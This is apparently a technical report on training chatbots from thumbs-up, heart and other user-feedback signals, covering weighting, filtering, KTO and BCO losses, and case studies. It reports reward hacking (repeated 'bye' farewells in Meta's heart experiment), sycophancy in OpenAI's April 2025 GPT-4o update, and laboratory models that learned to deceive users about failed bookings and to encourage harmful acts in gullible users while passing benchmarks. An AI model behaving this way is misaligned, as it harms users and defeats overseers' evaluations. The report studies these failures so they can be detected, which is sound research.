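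Experts should also label some of the rated responses. Otherwise the company can't tell whether user ratings differ from expert labels because of which responses users rated or because users and experts disagree. The BlenderBot figures made it possible to separate these two causes. But experts lack the user's context and may mark down an answer that was exactly what the user needed. They also can't label conversations the company has no permission to read.

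### Comparing like with like

Meta found that some uses of a chatbot attract more positive ratings than others, so a change in who uses the product can look like a change in quality. In the invented figures below, the new version is worse at both tasks, but its overall share of positive ratings is higher because more of its ratings come from role-play.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
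| Coding | 60% of 800 ratings | 57% of 400 ratings |
| Role-play | 90% of 200 ratings | 87% of 600 ratings |
| All ratings together | 66% | 75% |
| Weighted to 70% coding, 30% role-play | 69% | 66% |

The last row corrects this by calculating positivity separately for each use, then weighting both versions by the same shares of traffic. The same method can also correct for language and time period, since the kinds of people who rate Claude may have changed as the model improved. Ratings of different model versions should stay separate throughout.

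Nie and colleagues also adjust their sample when they select conversations for training, matching it to either real traffic or chosen targets for language, region, purpose and conversation length. At least 10% must be opening exchanges, and no single AI character may supply more than 3% of the conversations.

Weighting corrects for differences between groups but not within them. An angry programmer is more likely to rate than a contented one, and weighting programmers as a group doesn't remove that bias. In Morandi and Viswanathan's simulation, weighting by topic left an error of 0.2 points when only the topic affected who responded, but 25 points when satisfaction affected it too.

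Smaller groups make the comparison fairer but leave fewer ratings in each. If users rate 0.8% of responses, a group of 1,000 responses has about 8 ratings. A statistical model can pull the estimates for small groups towards the overall average, which makes them steadier but can hide a group that really is doing badly. Sorting by topic may also leave out unusual requests. Morandi and Viswanathan dropped 49% of the responses from their analysis because their automatic method couldn't place them in any topic.

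### Limiting the weight of heavy raters

Suppose 300 people leave one rating each and one enthusiast leaves 100. That person supplies a quarter of the data, and a model trained on it may favor short answers or puns even though no other user prefers them. If the company counts at most 5 ratings per person, the enthusiast's share falls to under 2%. It could instead keep all 100 ratings and give each a twentieth of the normal weight, which preserves more varied examples.

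How much a person's ratings vary matters as well as how many they give. A user who gives a thumbs-up to all 100 responses reveals almost nothing about which were better, while one who gives 60 thumbs-ups and 40 thumbs-downs shows which they preferred. Developers can compare each rating with that user's average, which removes much of the difference between generous and severe raters. This doesn't work for people who rate only once, and they may be the majority.

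Capping the number of ratings per user limits how much one person's habits can affect the data, but it doesn't correct for a habit that thousands of people share. If most users prefer to hear that their business plan is brilliant, limiting each of them to five ratings won't remove that bias. The cap can also discard good evidence, because some heavy raters may be professionals who test the chatbot carefully every day.

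### Assigning credit across turns

Users often rate an answer but not the clarifying question that led to it. The simplest correction is to treat the missing rating as unknown, rather than as 0, and leave the question out of the training data.

A developer who wants to encourage good questions can give them some of the credit for later approval. One way is to give the rated response full credit, the chatbot's previous message half, and the one before that a quarter. Suppose the chatbot asks a parent "Which strength is printed on the bottle?", learns that it is the stronger syrup, and correctly answers 6 ml. If the parent gives the answer a thumbs-up, the question gets a label of 0.5 instead of 0.

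But a useless question placed just before a good answer would earn the same 0.5, so a model could learn to ask about the child's favourite colour first. To find out whether a question helped, the developer could generate an answer without it and check whether that answer is worse. For the syrup it probably would be, since the chatbot would have to guess the strength. The test takes a lot of extra work, so it makes most sense for a sample of conversations, or for subjects such as medicine where asking first can prevent serious harm.

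Sharing credit also spreads any doubt about what a thumbs-up referred to over more messages.

### Balancing conversation endings

If users tend to press thumbs-up as they leave, farewells might make up 3,000 of 10,000 liked responses but only 500 of 10,000 disliked ones. A reward model could then score fairly well by learning that "have a good night" is a sign of quality. If the developer keeps only about 370 of the liked farewells, chosen at random, farewells will make up 5% of both groups, and the phrase will no longer help the model tell liked responses from disliked ones.

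Nie and colleagues use a more general form of this check. They compare preferred and rejected responses on features such as length, emojis and stock phrases. If a feature is much more common in the preferred responses, the model may learn to use it even where it doesn't improve the response. The same comparison would reveal an excess of farewells or compliments.

Even after a developer balances the endings, some people who gave a farewell a thumbs-up were rating an earlier answer. Balancing the endings also doesn't remove flattery from the middle of a conversation, where "what a thoughtful question" may come just before a wrong dose. A developer could balance compliments in the same way, but would then have to decide which ones were deserved.

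### Careless and hostile raters

Some users give ratings at random, and others deliberately give false ones. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju and colleagues tested ways to find both kinds of user in small simulated datasets. Each user labelled about ten messages as safe or unsafe, and in most tests half the users were unreliable.

The researchers first train a model on part of the data, use it to predict the labels in the rest, and flag the labels that disagree with its predictions as suspicious. They can then drop the flagged labels, drop every label from users whose labels are flagged too often, or combine the two. The table shows the error rate of a classifier trained on the remaining data.

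| What the researchers removed | Everyone honest | Half mostly give false labels | Half mostly label at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4% | 31% | 16% |
| Suspicious labels | 5% | 19% | 8% |
| Suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 13% |
| Suspicious users, then suspicious labels | 5% | 12% | 8% |
| All data from unreliable users, with perfect knowledge | 4% | 8% | 6% |

Careless users did less damage than hostile ones and were easier to deal with. Looking at each person's whole record helped against hostile users, because someone who gives one false label usually gives more. Dropping unreliable users entirely worked less well than the combined method, since most of them also gave some correct labels.

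Only 54% of the examples that the combined method removed from the data with false labels were troll examples. Against one type of hostile user, none of the methods did better than removing no examples. More generally, coordinated ratings can shift the behaviour of a model trained on them.

Ju and colleagues also tested the idea on 527 messages that members of the public had written to BlenderBot 3. A safety classifier was better at finding the messages that crowdworkers had judged poor or rude when it also considered the same user's other messages. This supports looking at users' records, but the test measured how well the classifier found bad messages, not false ratings. A person can insult a chatbot and still rate it honestly, as many of BlenderBot's ruder users seem to have done.

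All of these filters treat disagreement with the majority as a warning sign, which is risky when the majority is wrong. Suppose 50 parents give the 12 ml answer a thumbs-up and one pharmacist gives it a thumbs-down. Only the pharmacist is right, but the filters would mark that rating as suspicious. If the pharmacist often notices such errors, the filters might remove all their ratings. Before dropping a user, a developer should have someone check a few of the disputed answers, starting with those where a mistake could hurt somebody.

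## Training a model on single-response labels

After filtering and weighting, a developer has a dataset in which each row contains a prompt, a response and a label of 1 or 0. Developers usually train a reward model on these labels and use it for reinforcement learning. They can also train the chatbot directly on the labels, or use a reward model only to choose among responses the chatbot has already written.

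### Predicting the signal with a classifier

Most user-signal models are classifiers. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, the model produces a number $u(x,y)$, which the logistic function $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ turns into a probability. If $s$ is 1 when the user gave the signal and 0 when they didn't, the *cross-entropy loss* for one row is

$$L = -\big[s\log\sigma(u(x,y)) + (1-s)\log(1-\sigma(u(x,y)))\big].$$

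If the model predicts a 90% chance of a thumbs-up, the loss is 0.11 when the user gives one and 2.30 when the user gives a thumbs-down. Training reduces the average loss, which moves each prediction towards the rate at which similar responses received a thumbs-up.

Reward models for paired preferences normally use the *Bradley-Terry loss*,

$$L = -\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big),$$

where $r$ is the score, $y_c$ is the response the annotator chose and $y_r$ is the one they rejected. Only the difference between the scores matters, so the effect of an easy prompt cancels out. It doesn't cancel in the classifier, which can lower its loss just by recognising easy prompts. In return, the classifier's output means something by itself. A prediction of 0.9 is a claim about how often users will approve, while a Bradley-Terry score of 3 means nothing until there is another response to compare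 it with.

Han and colleagues measured how much accuracy a reward model loses when it is trained on single responses instead of pairs. They took a public dataset of paired preferences about helpfulness, kept one response from each pair at random, and labelled it 1 if the annotator had preferred it and 0 if not. A classifier trained on these labels was about 3% less accurate at picking the preferred response in new pairs than a Bradley-Terry model trained on full pairs, and the gap narrowed with more training samples. But the annotators had seen both responses before choosing, so each label still reflected a comparison, unlike a user's rating of a single response.

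### Why no reaction isn't a negative label

A thumbs-down is a real 0. Hearts and copies have no such counterpart, so a log of them contains some positive labels and a great many blanks. Wang and colleagues write the observed signal as

$$Y = Y^* \times T,$$

where $Y^*$ is 1 if the user liked the response and $T$ is 1 if the user was inclined to act on their opinion. A copy requires both, and a blank doesn't show which was missing.

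Suppose 80% of users like a response and 10% of those users copy it, while no one else does. The log then shows a copy for 8% of users and a blank for 92%. Users who liked the response make up 72 of those 92 percentage points, so a developer who labels every blank as a dislike will be wrong about 78% of them.

A classifier trained on single-response labels, such as whether the user copied the response, predicts the chance that the user liked the response multiplied by the chance that a satisfied user acts. If that second chance were the same for every response, all the predictions would be too low by the same factor and the ranking would still be right, but in practice it varies. If half of users like a mediocre factual answer and 40% of those copy it, its copy rate is 20%. If 95% like an excellent reply in a casual chat and 2% of those copy it, its copy rate is only 1.9%, so the classifier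 would rank it below the mediocre answer. Training the chatbot on these predictions could teach it to write whatever people tend to copy, such as a list of tips for a bereaved user who wanted to talk.

Wang and colleagues' two models, which estimate the probability $p$ that the user liked the response and the probability $t$ that the user was inclined to act, give each blank a fractional label. The chance that a blank hides a satisfied user is

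$$\frac{p(1-t)}{1-pt}.$$

In the example, this is 0.8 × 0.9 / 0.92, or 78%, so the blank counts as 78% of a positive label and 22% of a negative one. Training then updates both estimates and repeats the calculation.

In a simulation with safety data, the corrected model explained 79% of the variation in true preferences. That fell to 68% when the researchers assumed that every user who didn't react was dissatisfied, and to 65% when they stopped the model from learning how the inclination to react varied. On another dataset, the corrected model's lead over the method that treats missing reactions as negative was about 65 percentage points when 10% of satisfied users reacted, and 10 points when 90% did. Treating missing reactions as negative therefore does the most harm when reactions are rare, and real reactions can be far rarer than in this test.

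A simpler correction comes from *positive-unlabeled learning*, which trains on known positives and on unlabeled examples that may be positive or negative. A developer calculates the loss as if every unlabeled example were negative, then uses the known positives to estimate and subtract the part that hidden positives contributed. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, use this method to adapt a model to one person. They treat that person's past writing as positive and other people's as negative, although much of the latter would suit the person too. Because the subtraction can produce a negative loss, they stop it at zero. For chatbot logs, the correction depends on the assumption that satisfied users who didn't react liked the same sort of responses as those who did, which is doubtful.

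A developer can also label responses that received no reaction as 0 and treat the model's output only as a prediction of whether a user will react, as Meta did with heart reactions.

### Meta's Love reactions

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a response to give it a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. About 0.1% of responses get one. Han and colleagues chose this signal partly because it was associated with *retention*, which they defined as being active 8 to 14 days after first using the chatbot. When the share of responses that a user hearted on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of retention were 8% higher. The same difference in the share of thumbs-ups was associated with 5% higher odds, and in the share of thumbs-downs with 7% lower odds.

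The analysis controlled for first-day chatbot use and other factors, but it doesn't show that hearts, or the responses that receive them, cause people to return. Cheerful people who already like the product may both give more hearts and return more often.

A random sample of a million responses would contain only about 1,000 hearts, so a classifier could be 99.9% accurate by always predicting no heart. Han and colleagues therefore *upsampled* the positives, so that hearted responses made up 100,000 of the million training examples. Their classifier, built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, scored a hearted response higher than an unhearted one 85% of the time. It was poor at telling factual responses from non-factual ones, and the researchers concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style.

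Upsampling also changes what the scores mean. In the training data, the odds of a heart are 0.1/0.9, or 1 to 9. In live traffic they are 0.001/0.999, or 1 to 999. Upsampling therefore made the odds 111 times too high, and a developer has to divide by 111 to correct them:

$$\frac{p_{\text{live}}}{1-p_{\text{live}}} = \frac{1}{111}\times\frac{p_{\text{score}}}{1-p_{\text{score}}}.$$

| Classifier's score | Chance of a heart in live traffic |
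|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05% |
| 0.10 | 0.1% |
| 0.50 | 0.9% |
| 0.90 | 7.5% |

A score of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of about 0.9%, not 50%. Correcting the scores to give actual probabilities never changes the order of two responses, so a developer who only wants the best of several candidates can skip this step.

A model can have a higher average score than another and still get fewer hearts. Suppose one model's responses all score 0.5, while half of another's score 0.9 and half score 0.05. The first model has the higher average, 0.5 against 0.475, but its responses would get hearts 0.9% of the time, compared with 3.8% for the second model's. Anyone who compares models by average score should therefore convert each score to a probability of getting a heart before averaging.

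Han and colleagues found that average scores predicted live results well. They scored ten earlier versions of the chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts and compared the averages with changes in how often users gave hearts when they tried each version. The correlation was 0.95. With ten versions, the 95% interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, so the relationship is strong. However, none of these versions had been trained to earn hearts, and a score can stop predicting live results well once a model is trained to raise it.

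The researchers then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three weighted a helpfulness reward at 0.7 and a safety reward at 0.3, and differed only in the weight on predicted hearts.

| | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts in the live A/B test | Baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average predicted-heart score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
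| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in testing | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Users gave more heart reactions, with the largest increases in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The responses became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their length hardly changed.

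Han and colleagues report the falls in helpfulness as 4% and 16%. These percentages are hard to interpret because a Bradley-Terry score has no natural zero, and adding 10 to every score would make them tiny. The differences between scores are more informative. If the scores are on the scale of the loss above, a gap of 0.07 means that annotators would prefer the baseline's response about 52% of the time, and a gap of 0.25 means about 56%. So the larger heart weight reduced helpfulness noticeably and the smaller one reduced it slightly.

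The chatbot got some of its hearts by saying goodbye. People often give a heart as they leave, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The version with the largest heart weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish. Han and colleagues saw no visible reward hacking in the version with a weight of 0.1. That assessment seems too favorable, since this version's use of "bye" nearly tripled and it asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. In one of their examples, it responds to a user's greeting by saying it was nice chatting and wishing them a wonderful day.

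The researchers suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is already high, instead of adding the two scores. With a sum, enough predicted hearts can make up for an unhelpful answer. A minimum helpfulness score would prevent this, provided the helpfulness model gives premature goodbyes a low score.

### What a rare signal costs in an A/B test

Each version in the live test answered at least a million prompts. At a baseline rate of 0.1%, a million prompts produce about 1,000 hearts for the baseline, 1,097 for the version with a weight of 0.1 and 1,280 for the version with a weight of 0.3. The smaller gain, 97 hearts, is about twice the difference of 46 that chance alone would typically produce.

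This gives a p-value of 0.034. If users were equally likely to give either version a heart, a difference at least this large would arise 3.4% of the time. The 95% interval for the gain runs from 0.7% to 18.7%, so the gain could be trivial or twice the reported size. If users gave hearts to 10% of responses, measuring the same relative gain with the same confidence would have taken about 9,000 prompts per version.

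Even a p-value of 0.034 is probably too low, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent. Meta assigned users rather than individual prompts to versions, and one enthusiastic user can give dozens of hearts. If this clustering doubled the variance, the p-value for the smaller gain would rise to about 0.13, but the larger gain would still be very unlikely to be due to chance.

Small losses are even harder to detect. A developer would need nearly 40 million prompts per version to have an 80% chance of noticing a 2% fall in hearts. A developer who relies on a rare signal can therefore easily release a slightly worse model without knowing it.

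### Training directly on good and bad labels

A developer can also train the chatbot on the labels without building a reward model. The best-known method of this kind for pairs is *direct preference optimization* (DPO). It compares the chatbot with a *reference model*, usually a frozen copy from before this stage of training. For each response it calculates

$$r(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

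where $\pi_\theta$ is the chatbot's probability of writing the response and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's. If training has doubled the probability, $r$ is 0.69, and if nothing has changed, it is 0. DPO then uses this quantity as the score in a Bradley-Terry loss,

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)]\big),$$

where $\beta$ is a setting that controls how far the chatbot moves from the reference model.

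With a single label there is no rejected response to subtract. Ethayarajh and colleagues replace it with a reference point, $z_0$. Their method is Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. The loss is

$$L_{\text{KTO}} = \begin{cases}\lambda_D\,[1-\sigma(\beta(r(x,y)-z_0))] & \text{for a good response}\\ \lambda_U\,[1-\sigma(\beta(z_0-r(x,y)))] & \text{for a bad response.}\end{cases}$$

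Training can reduce this loss by raising $r$ above $z_0$ for good responses and lowering it below $z_0$ for bad ones. With $\beta = 0.1$, $r = 10$, $z_0 = 4$ and a weight of 1, the loss is 0.35 if the user liked the response and 0.65 if they didn't.

In theory, $z_0$ is the average of $r$ over everything the chatbot might now write, which measures how far it has moved from the reference model overall. If training makes a liked response more likely in a crude way that changes everything else too, $z_0$ rises along with $r$ and the loss hardly improves. Calculating this average would require generating a lot of new text, so KTO estimates it from mismatched examples. It takes a small batch of training rows, pairs each prompt with the response to a different prompt, averages $r$ over these pairs and replaces a negative result with 0. If a batch contains the syrup question and a request for a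 recipe, one mismatch pairs the syrup question with the recipe.

Every row in the batch shares the same $z_0$, so it doesn't correct for easy and hard prompts.

The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ compensate for unequal numbers of good and bad labels. If there are $n_D$ good responses and $n_U$ bad ones, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend

$$1 \le \frac{\lambda_D n_D}{\lambda_U n_U} \le \frac{3}{2}.$$

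With one good response for every ten bad ones, the weight on bad responses, $\lambda_U$, stays at 1 and the weight on good responses, $\lambda_D$, should be between 10 and 15. If 80% of ratings are thumbs-ups, as on Claude, $\lambda_D$ can stay at 1 and $\lambda_U$ should be between about 2.7 and 4. These ranges give good responses slightly more total weight, which worked best on most benchmarks. For tasks where avoiding bad output matters more, such as preventing toxic replies, *KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* suggests giving bad responses more weight instead.

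The KTO loss flattens out when $r$ is far from $z_0$ in either direction, so the chatbot learns very little from examples that it has already learned or that strongly contradict what it has learned. This can limit the effect of mislabelled data, but it can also stop the chatbot from learning from examples that are correct but difficult. The flattening offers little protection at the start of training, when the chatbot and the reference model are identical, so $r$ and $z_0$ are both 0 and every example is at the steepest part of the curve. It also can't help when many users make the same mistake, because their labels agree with one another.

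A model trained with KTO scored 53.5% on GSM8K, a test of school-level maths problems. Training without the reference point lowered the score to 49.5%, and training with a logarithmic loss that doesn't flatten out for badly wrong examples lowered it to 42.5%.

### Binary classifier optimization

Cross-entropy can also train the chatbot directly, with $\beta r$ in place of the classifier's output. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, explain why this should work. For any numbers $a$ and $b$,

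$$(1+e^{-a})(1+e^{-b}) = 1 + e^{-(a+b)} + e^{-a} + e^{-b}.$$

The right-hand side is larger than $1+e^{-(a+b)}$, so taking logarithms gives

$$-\log\sigma(a+b) < -\log\sigma(a) - \log\sigma(b).$$

If $a$ is $\beta r$ for the good response and $b$ is $-\beta r$ for the bad one, the left-hand side is the DPO loss and the right-hand side is the cross-entropy loss for two separate labels. The cross-entropy loss is therefore always higher than the DPO loss, so reducing it lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss.

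The limit is useful only if the extra terms, $e^{-a}+e^{-b}$, are small. Suppose the good response has a $\beta r$ of 5 and the bad one has 3. The extra terms then come to 20.1, although the responses are in the right order. Subtracting 4 from both values reduces the extra terms to 0.74. Binary classifier optimization (BCO) therefore subtracts a shift, $\delta$, halfway between the average for good responses and the average for bad ones:

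$$L_{\text{BCO}} = \begin{cases}-\log\sigma(\beta r(x,y)-\delta) & \text{for a good response}\\ -w(x)\log\sigma(\delta-\beta r(x,y)) & \text{for a bad response.}\end{cases}$$

The shift $\delta$ should give the average for good responses and the average for bad ones equal weight, however many labels each group has. Ma and colleagues warn that standard BCO averages all the responses in a batch together, which pulls $\delta$ towards the larger group's average. If good responses average 2 and bad ones −2, the midpoint is 0, but a batch with 90% bad responses averages −1.6. Ma and colleagues instead keep a running average for each group and use the midpoint of the two.

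The weight $w(x)$ deals with another problem of unpaired data. If a chatbot writes well but codes badly, most thumbs-ups will be about writing and most thumbs-downs about code. Jung and colleagues train a small classifier to estimate, from the prompt alone, whether its label is a thumbs-up, and set

$$w(x) = \frac{P(\text{thumbs-up}\mid x)}{P(\text{thumbs-down}\mid x)}.$$

A thumbs-down on a writing prompt with an 80% chance of a thumbs-up gets a weight of 4, while one on a coding prompt with a 20% chance gets 0.25. With these weights, the thumbs-downs cover roughly the same mix of prompts as the thumbs-ups, so training is less likely to teach the chatbot that everything about code is bad. The drawback is that complaints count least on the tasks where the chatbot fails most, often the ones developers most want to fix.

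Jung and colleagues tested BCO on responses with helpfulness scores, counting the top score as a thumbs-up and anything lower as a thumbs-down. GPT-4 compared the trained models' answers with GPT-3.5's. A small model trained with plain cross-entropy won 12.2% of comparisons. Adding only the shift raised this to 13.8%, adding only the prompt weights to 14.8%, and adding both to 16.2%. KTO did not improve the small model on two of the three datasets. As with real ratings, the prompts differed between thumbs-up and thumbs-down responses, but the labels did not reflect real users' moods and mistakes.

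### Comparisons with paired methods

In recent tests, the choice between KTO and DPO has made little consistent difference. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained models of four sizes on maths problems, using the same code and data for each method. The table gives the percentage of GSM8K problems each model solved.

| Model size (parameters) | Before training | DPO | KTO |
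|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 19.6% | 34.0% | 33.8% |
| 1.5 billion | 31.2% | 49.1% | 51.2% |
| 3 billion | 10.7% | 14.4% | 15.3% |
| 7 billion | 75.8% | 83.9% | 80.2% |

The scores dip at 3 billion parameters because that model often gave answers in the wrong format. KTO was slightly ahead at two sizes and behind at the other two, and its lead at 1.5 billion is small enough to be chance. Li also compared DPO with 19 alternatives, including KTO, at 1.5 billion, and none was significantly better. Li estimates that changing the loss function shifts scores by about 1 percentage point, while changing the model's size shifts them by about 50.

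Results for code are similar. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) compares DPO and KTO on the same pool of programs, with labels based on whether each program passed its tests. Across seven benchmark scores, the two methods never differed by more than 1.2 points.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, trained models on preferences about summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on news articles. When a Llama model had first learned from examples of both kinds of summary, DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones 68.5% of the time and KTO's 55.4%. When the researchers instead used synthetic preferences about news articles, KTO won 83.0% of the time and DPO 78.5%. Changing the data thus raised KTO's win rate by 27.6 points, more than twice the 13.1-point gap between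 the two methods on the Reddit preferences. The synthetic data also made the models' summaries much less varied.

These studies compare the methods fairly, but they don't compare real thumbs ratings with real paired preferences. They mostly split pairs into single labels, so every bad response has a good response to the same prompt elsewhere in the data. Ethayarajh and colleagues came closer to real conditions by keeping only one response per prompt. With 72% less data, a model trained with KTO beat the reference answers 63.1% of the time, compared with 60.0% for DPO on full pairs. The margins of error are over 3 points, so this is better read as a tie. A tie is still a good result for single labels, although these labels came from careful annotation rather than casual user ratings.

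KTO, BCO and DPO all train on existing responses, so the chatbot can't find new ways to exploit a reward model. It can still copy habits in the labelled responses, and if farewells get most of the thumbs-ups, it will say goodbye more often. Training only on old responses may also limit how much the chatbot improves. In Li's study, which used maths problems, the best reinforcement-learning method had the model write new answers during training and reached 58.0% at 1.5 billion parameters, 9 points above DPO. But maths answers are easy to check, and a reward model trained on user signals scores new responses much less reliably.

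### Using scores only to choose between responses

The most cautious option is to use the scores only to select training examples. Nie and colleagues did this when they trained Meta's social chatbot to imitate top-ranked responses, keeping the best response to a prompt only if it scored above a threshold. Developers can read the selected examples before training and remove any that look wrong.

A fixed threshold again favors responses to easy prompts. Even with accurate predictions, a threshold of 0.8 would keep the clumsy teaspoon answer and reject the excellent rash answer. A better rule would keep a response if it scores well above the other candidates for the same prompt.

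Selection can also produce reward hacking if a developer repeats it often enough. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's responses contain a needless goodbye and the reward model always scores these highest. If the developer keeps the best of every four responses, 3.9% of the resulting dataset will contain one. If the next version imitates that dataset perfectly and the developer repeats the process, the share rises to 15%. Han and colleagues' training also chose the best of four responses at each step, for around 10,000 steps, which was enough to spread "bye". The safety of this approach therefore depends on using few rounds and checking what each one selects.

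User-signal scores are safest for choosing between responses that have already passed a quality check. If the chatbot writes five answers to the syrup question and two wrongly give 12 ml, a program or a pharmacist can remove those two first. The user-signal model can then pick the clearest of the three that give 6 ml.

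## Checking a model trained on user approval

In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT model trained partly on thumbs ratings, and withdrew it within days because it flattered and agreed with users too readily. OpenAI's tests before the release had looked good. Later experiments help explain how this can happen and suggest which checks might catch it.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing the update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

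The update combined several changes, including new uses of feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. In its 2 May account, OpenAI was more certain about some points than others.

| Point | How certain OpenAI was |
|---|---|
| The update added a reward based on thumbs ratings | Stated as fact |
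| Offline tests generally looked good, and A/B testers seemed to like the model | Stated as fact |
| Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off | Stated as fact |
| No launch test tracked sycophancy | Stated as fact |
| Together, the changes weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check | "We believe" |
| User feedback amplified the shift towards agreeing with people | "Likely" |
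| Memory made it worse | Seen in some cases, with no evidence of a broad effect |

The account is good evidence about how the release process failed, but weaker evidence about what made the model sycophantic. OpenAI could have measured how much the thumbs reward contributed by training the same model without it and comparing the two, but it published no such comparison.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a firmer explanation in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. They report that OpenAI teams examined the update and concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

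The two accounts also differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in this version. Either way, OpenAI launched the version because of positive signals from users.

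### Why the A/B test couldn't catch it

OpenAI's A/B tests measured thumbs ratings, preferences between responses shown side by side, and usage. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, users preferred the new version's responses and were more likely to return to it daily. Flattery can improve all of these results, so they don't independently confirm one another.

Suppose 1,000 people try each version, and 100 in each group hold a mistaken belief that comes up in the conversation. Of these, 60% approve when the chatbot corrects them and 85% approve when it agrees. The old version corrects 80 of the 100, and the new one corrects 20.

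| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken users whom the chatbot corrects | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Mistaken users who approve | 65 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Other users who approve | 720 of 900 | 720 of 900 |
| Overall approval | 78.5% | 80% |

The new version's approval rating is 1.5 points higher because it corrects fewer people. Random assignment shows that the new version caused the increase, but not whether it deserved the extra approval. Training on thumbs ratings had rewarded the model for getting approval.

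An A/B test also compares a new version only with the current one, so if every update is slightly more flattering than the last, each comparison can look harmless. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and the late-March update was one of them.

### A laboratory test with simulated users

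Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) that training on approval can produce much worse behaviour than flattery. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, on ratings from users simulated by other language models.

| Setting | The user's situation | What the model learned to do |
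|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Strongly wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | Encourage it |
| Booking help | Can't see that the booking tool has failed | Say the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on an action | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the risks and encourage it |
| Political questions | Reveals an opinion through the question | Agree, however extreme the opinion |

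The researchers trained models in repeated rounds using KTO, which trains directly on good and bad labels. In each round, the current model talked to simulated users. The researchers labelled the conversations with especially high ratings good and those with especially low ratings bad, then used KTO to train the next model. Because each new model generates the next round's data, a slightly too encouraging answer can grow into a dangerous one. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. It also appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

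At first, all the simulated users would reward harmful answers. This is realistic for the booking failure, which nobody can see, but not for therapy-style conversations, where many people would object. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy test with only 2% of users "gameable", meaning that they would reward harmful encouragement. These users were described in ways that implied they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and the others in ways that implied they were independent. The model learned to encourage harm in the 2% and give the other 98% appropriate advice. It could still do this when the descriptions didn't call anyone gullible.

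An average score can easily miss a model that encourages harm only with gameable users. If 2% of users are gameable, a random sample of 500 conversations would include only about 10 with them, so the model could encourage harm in all 10 and still score 98%. On standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% gameable users scored no worse than the original model.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix in examples from public safety datasets, which made up as much as 75% of the training data. This reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly but improved benchmark scores, so the model appeared safer than it was. A model can learn from both kinds of data without much conflict by refusing the obviously dangerous requests in the safety examples while still encouraging the users who reward it.

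The second remedy was to have a judge model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. The researchers tried several versions, including a detailed list of principles and a five-point scale. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best. In the therapy and political settings, the judge identified most of the harmful conversations, yet the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from lying about bookings, but it instead learned to discourage people from travelling, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The judge was worse at detecting this behaviour, and real customers might also find it harder to notice.

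### How well simulated users represent real ones

The experiment shows what a model can learn if some users reward harmful advice, but not how many real people would do so, because the researchers instructed the simulated users in how to react. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the advice setting is the least realistic, because users who took the harmful action always had a good experience and then rated the chatbot more highly.

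*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with real ones. The real users were 530 people from 52 countries, who talked to four models and ranked them. GPT-4o then did the same while playing each person, using that person's background and stated values.

On average, the simulated users ranked the four models in the same order as people did, but they were much worse at predicting individuals' choices. A simulated user chose the same favourite as its human counterpart 32% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. People's numerical ratings matched their stated favourite 69% of the time. The simulated users also ranked the model listed first in their instructions as best 45% of the time, compared with 24% for people.

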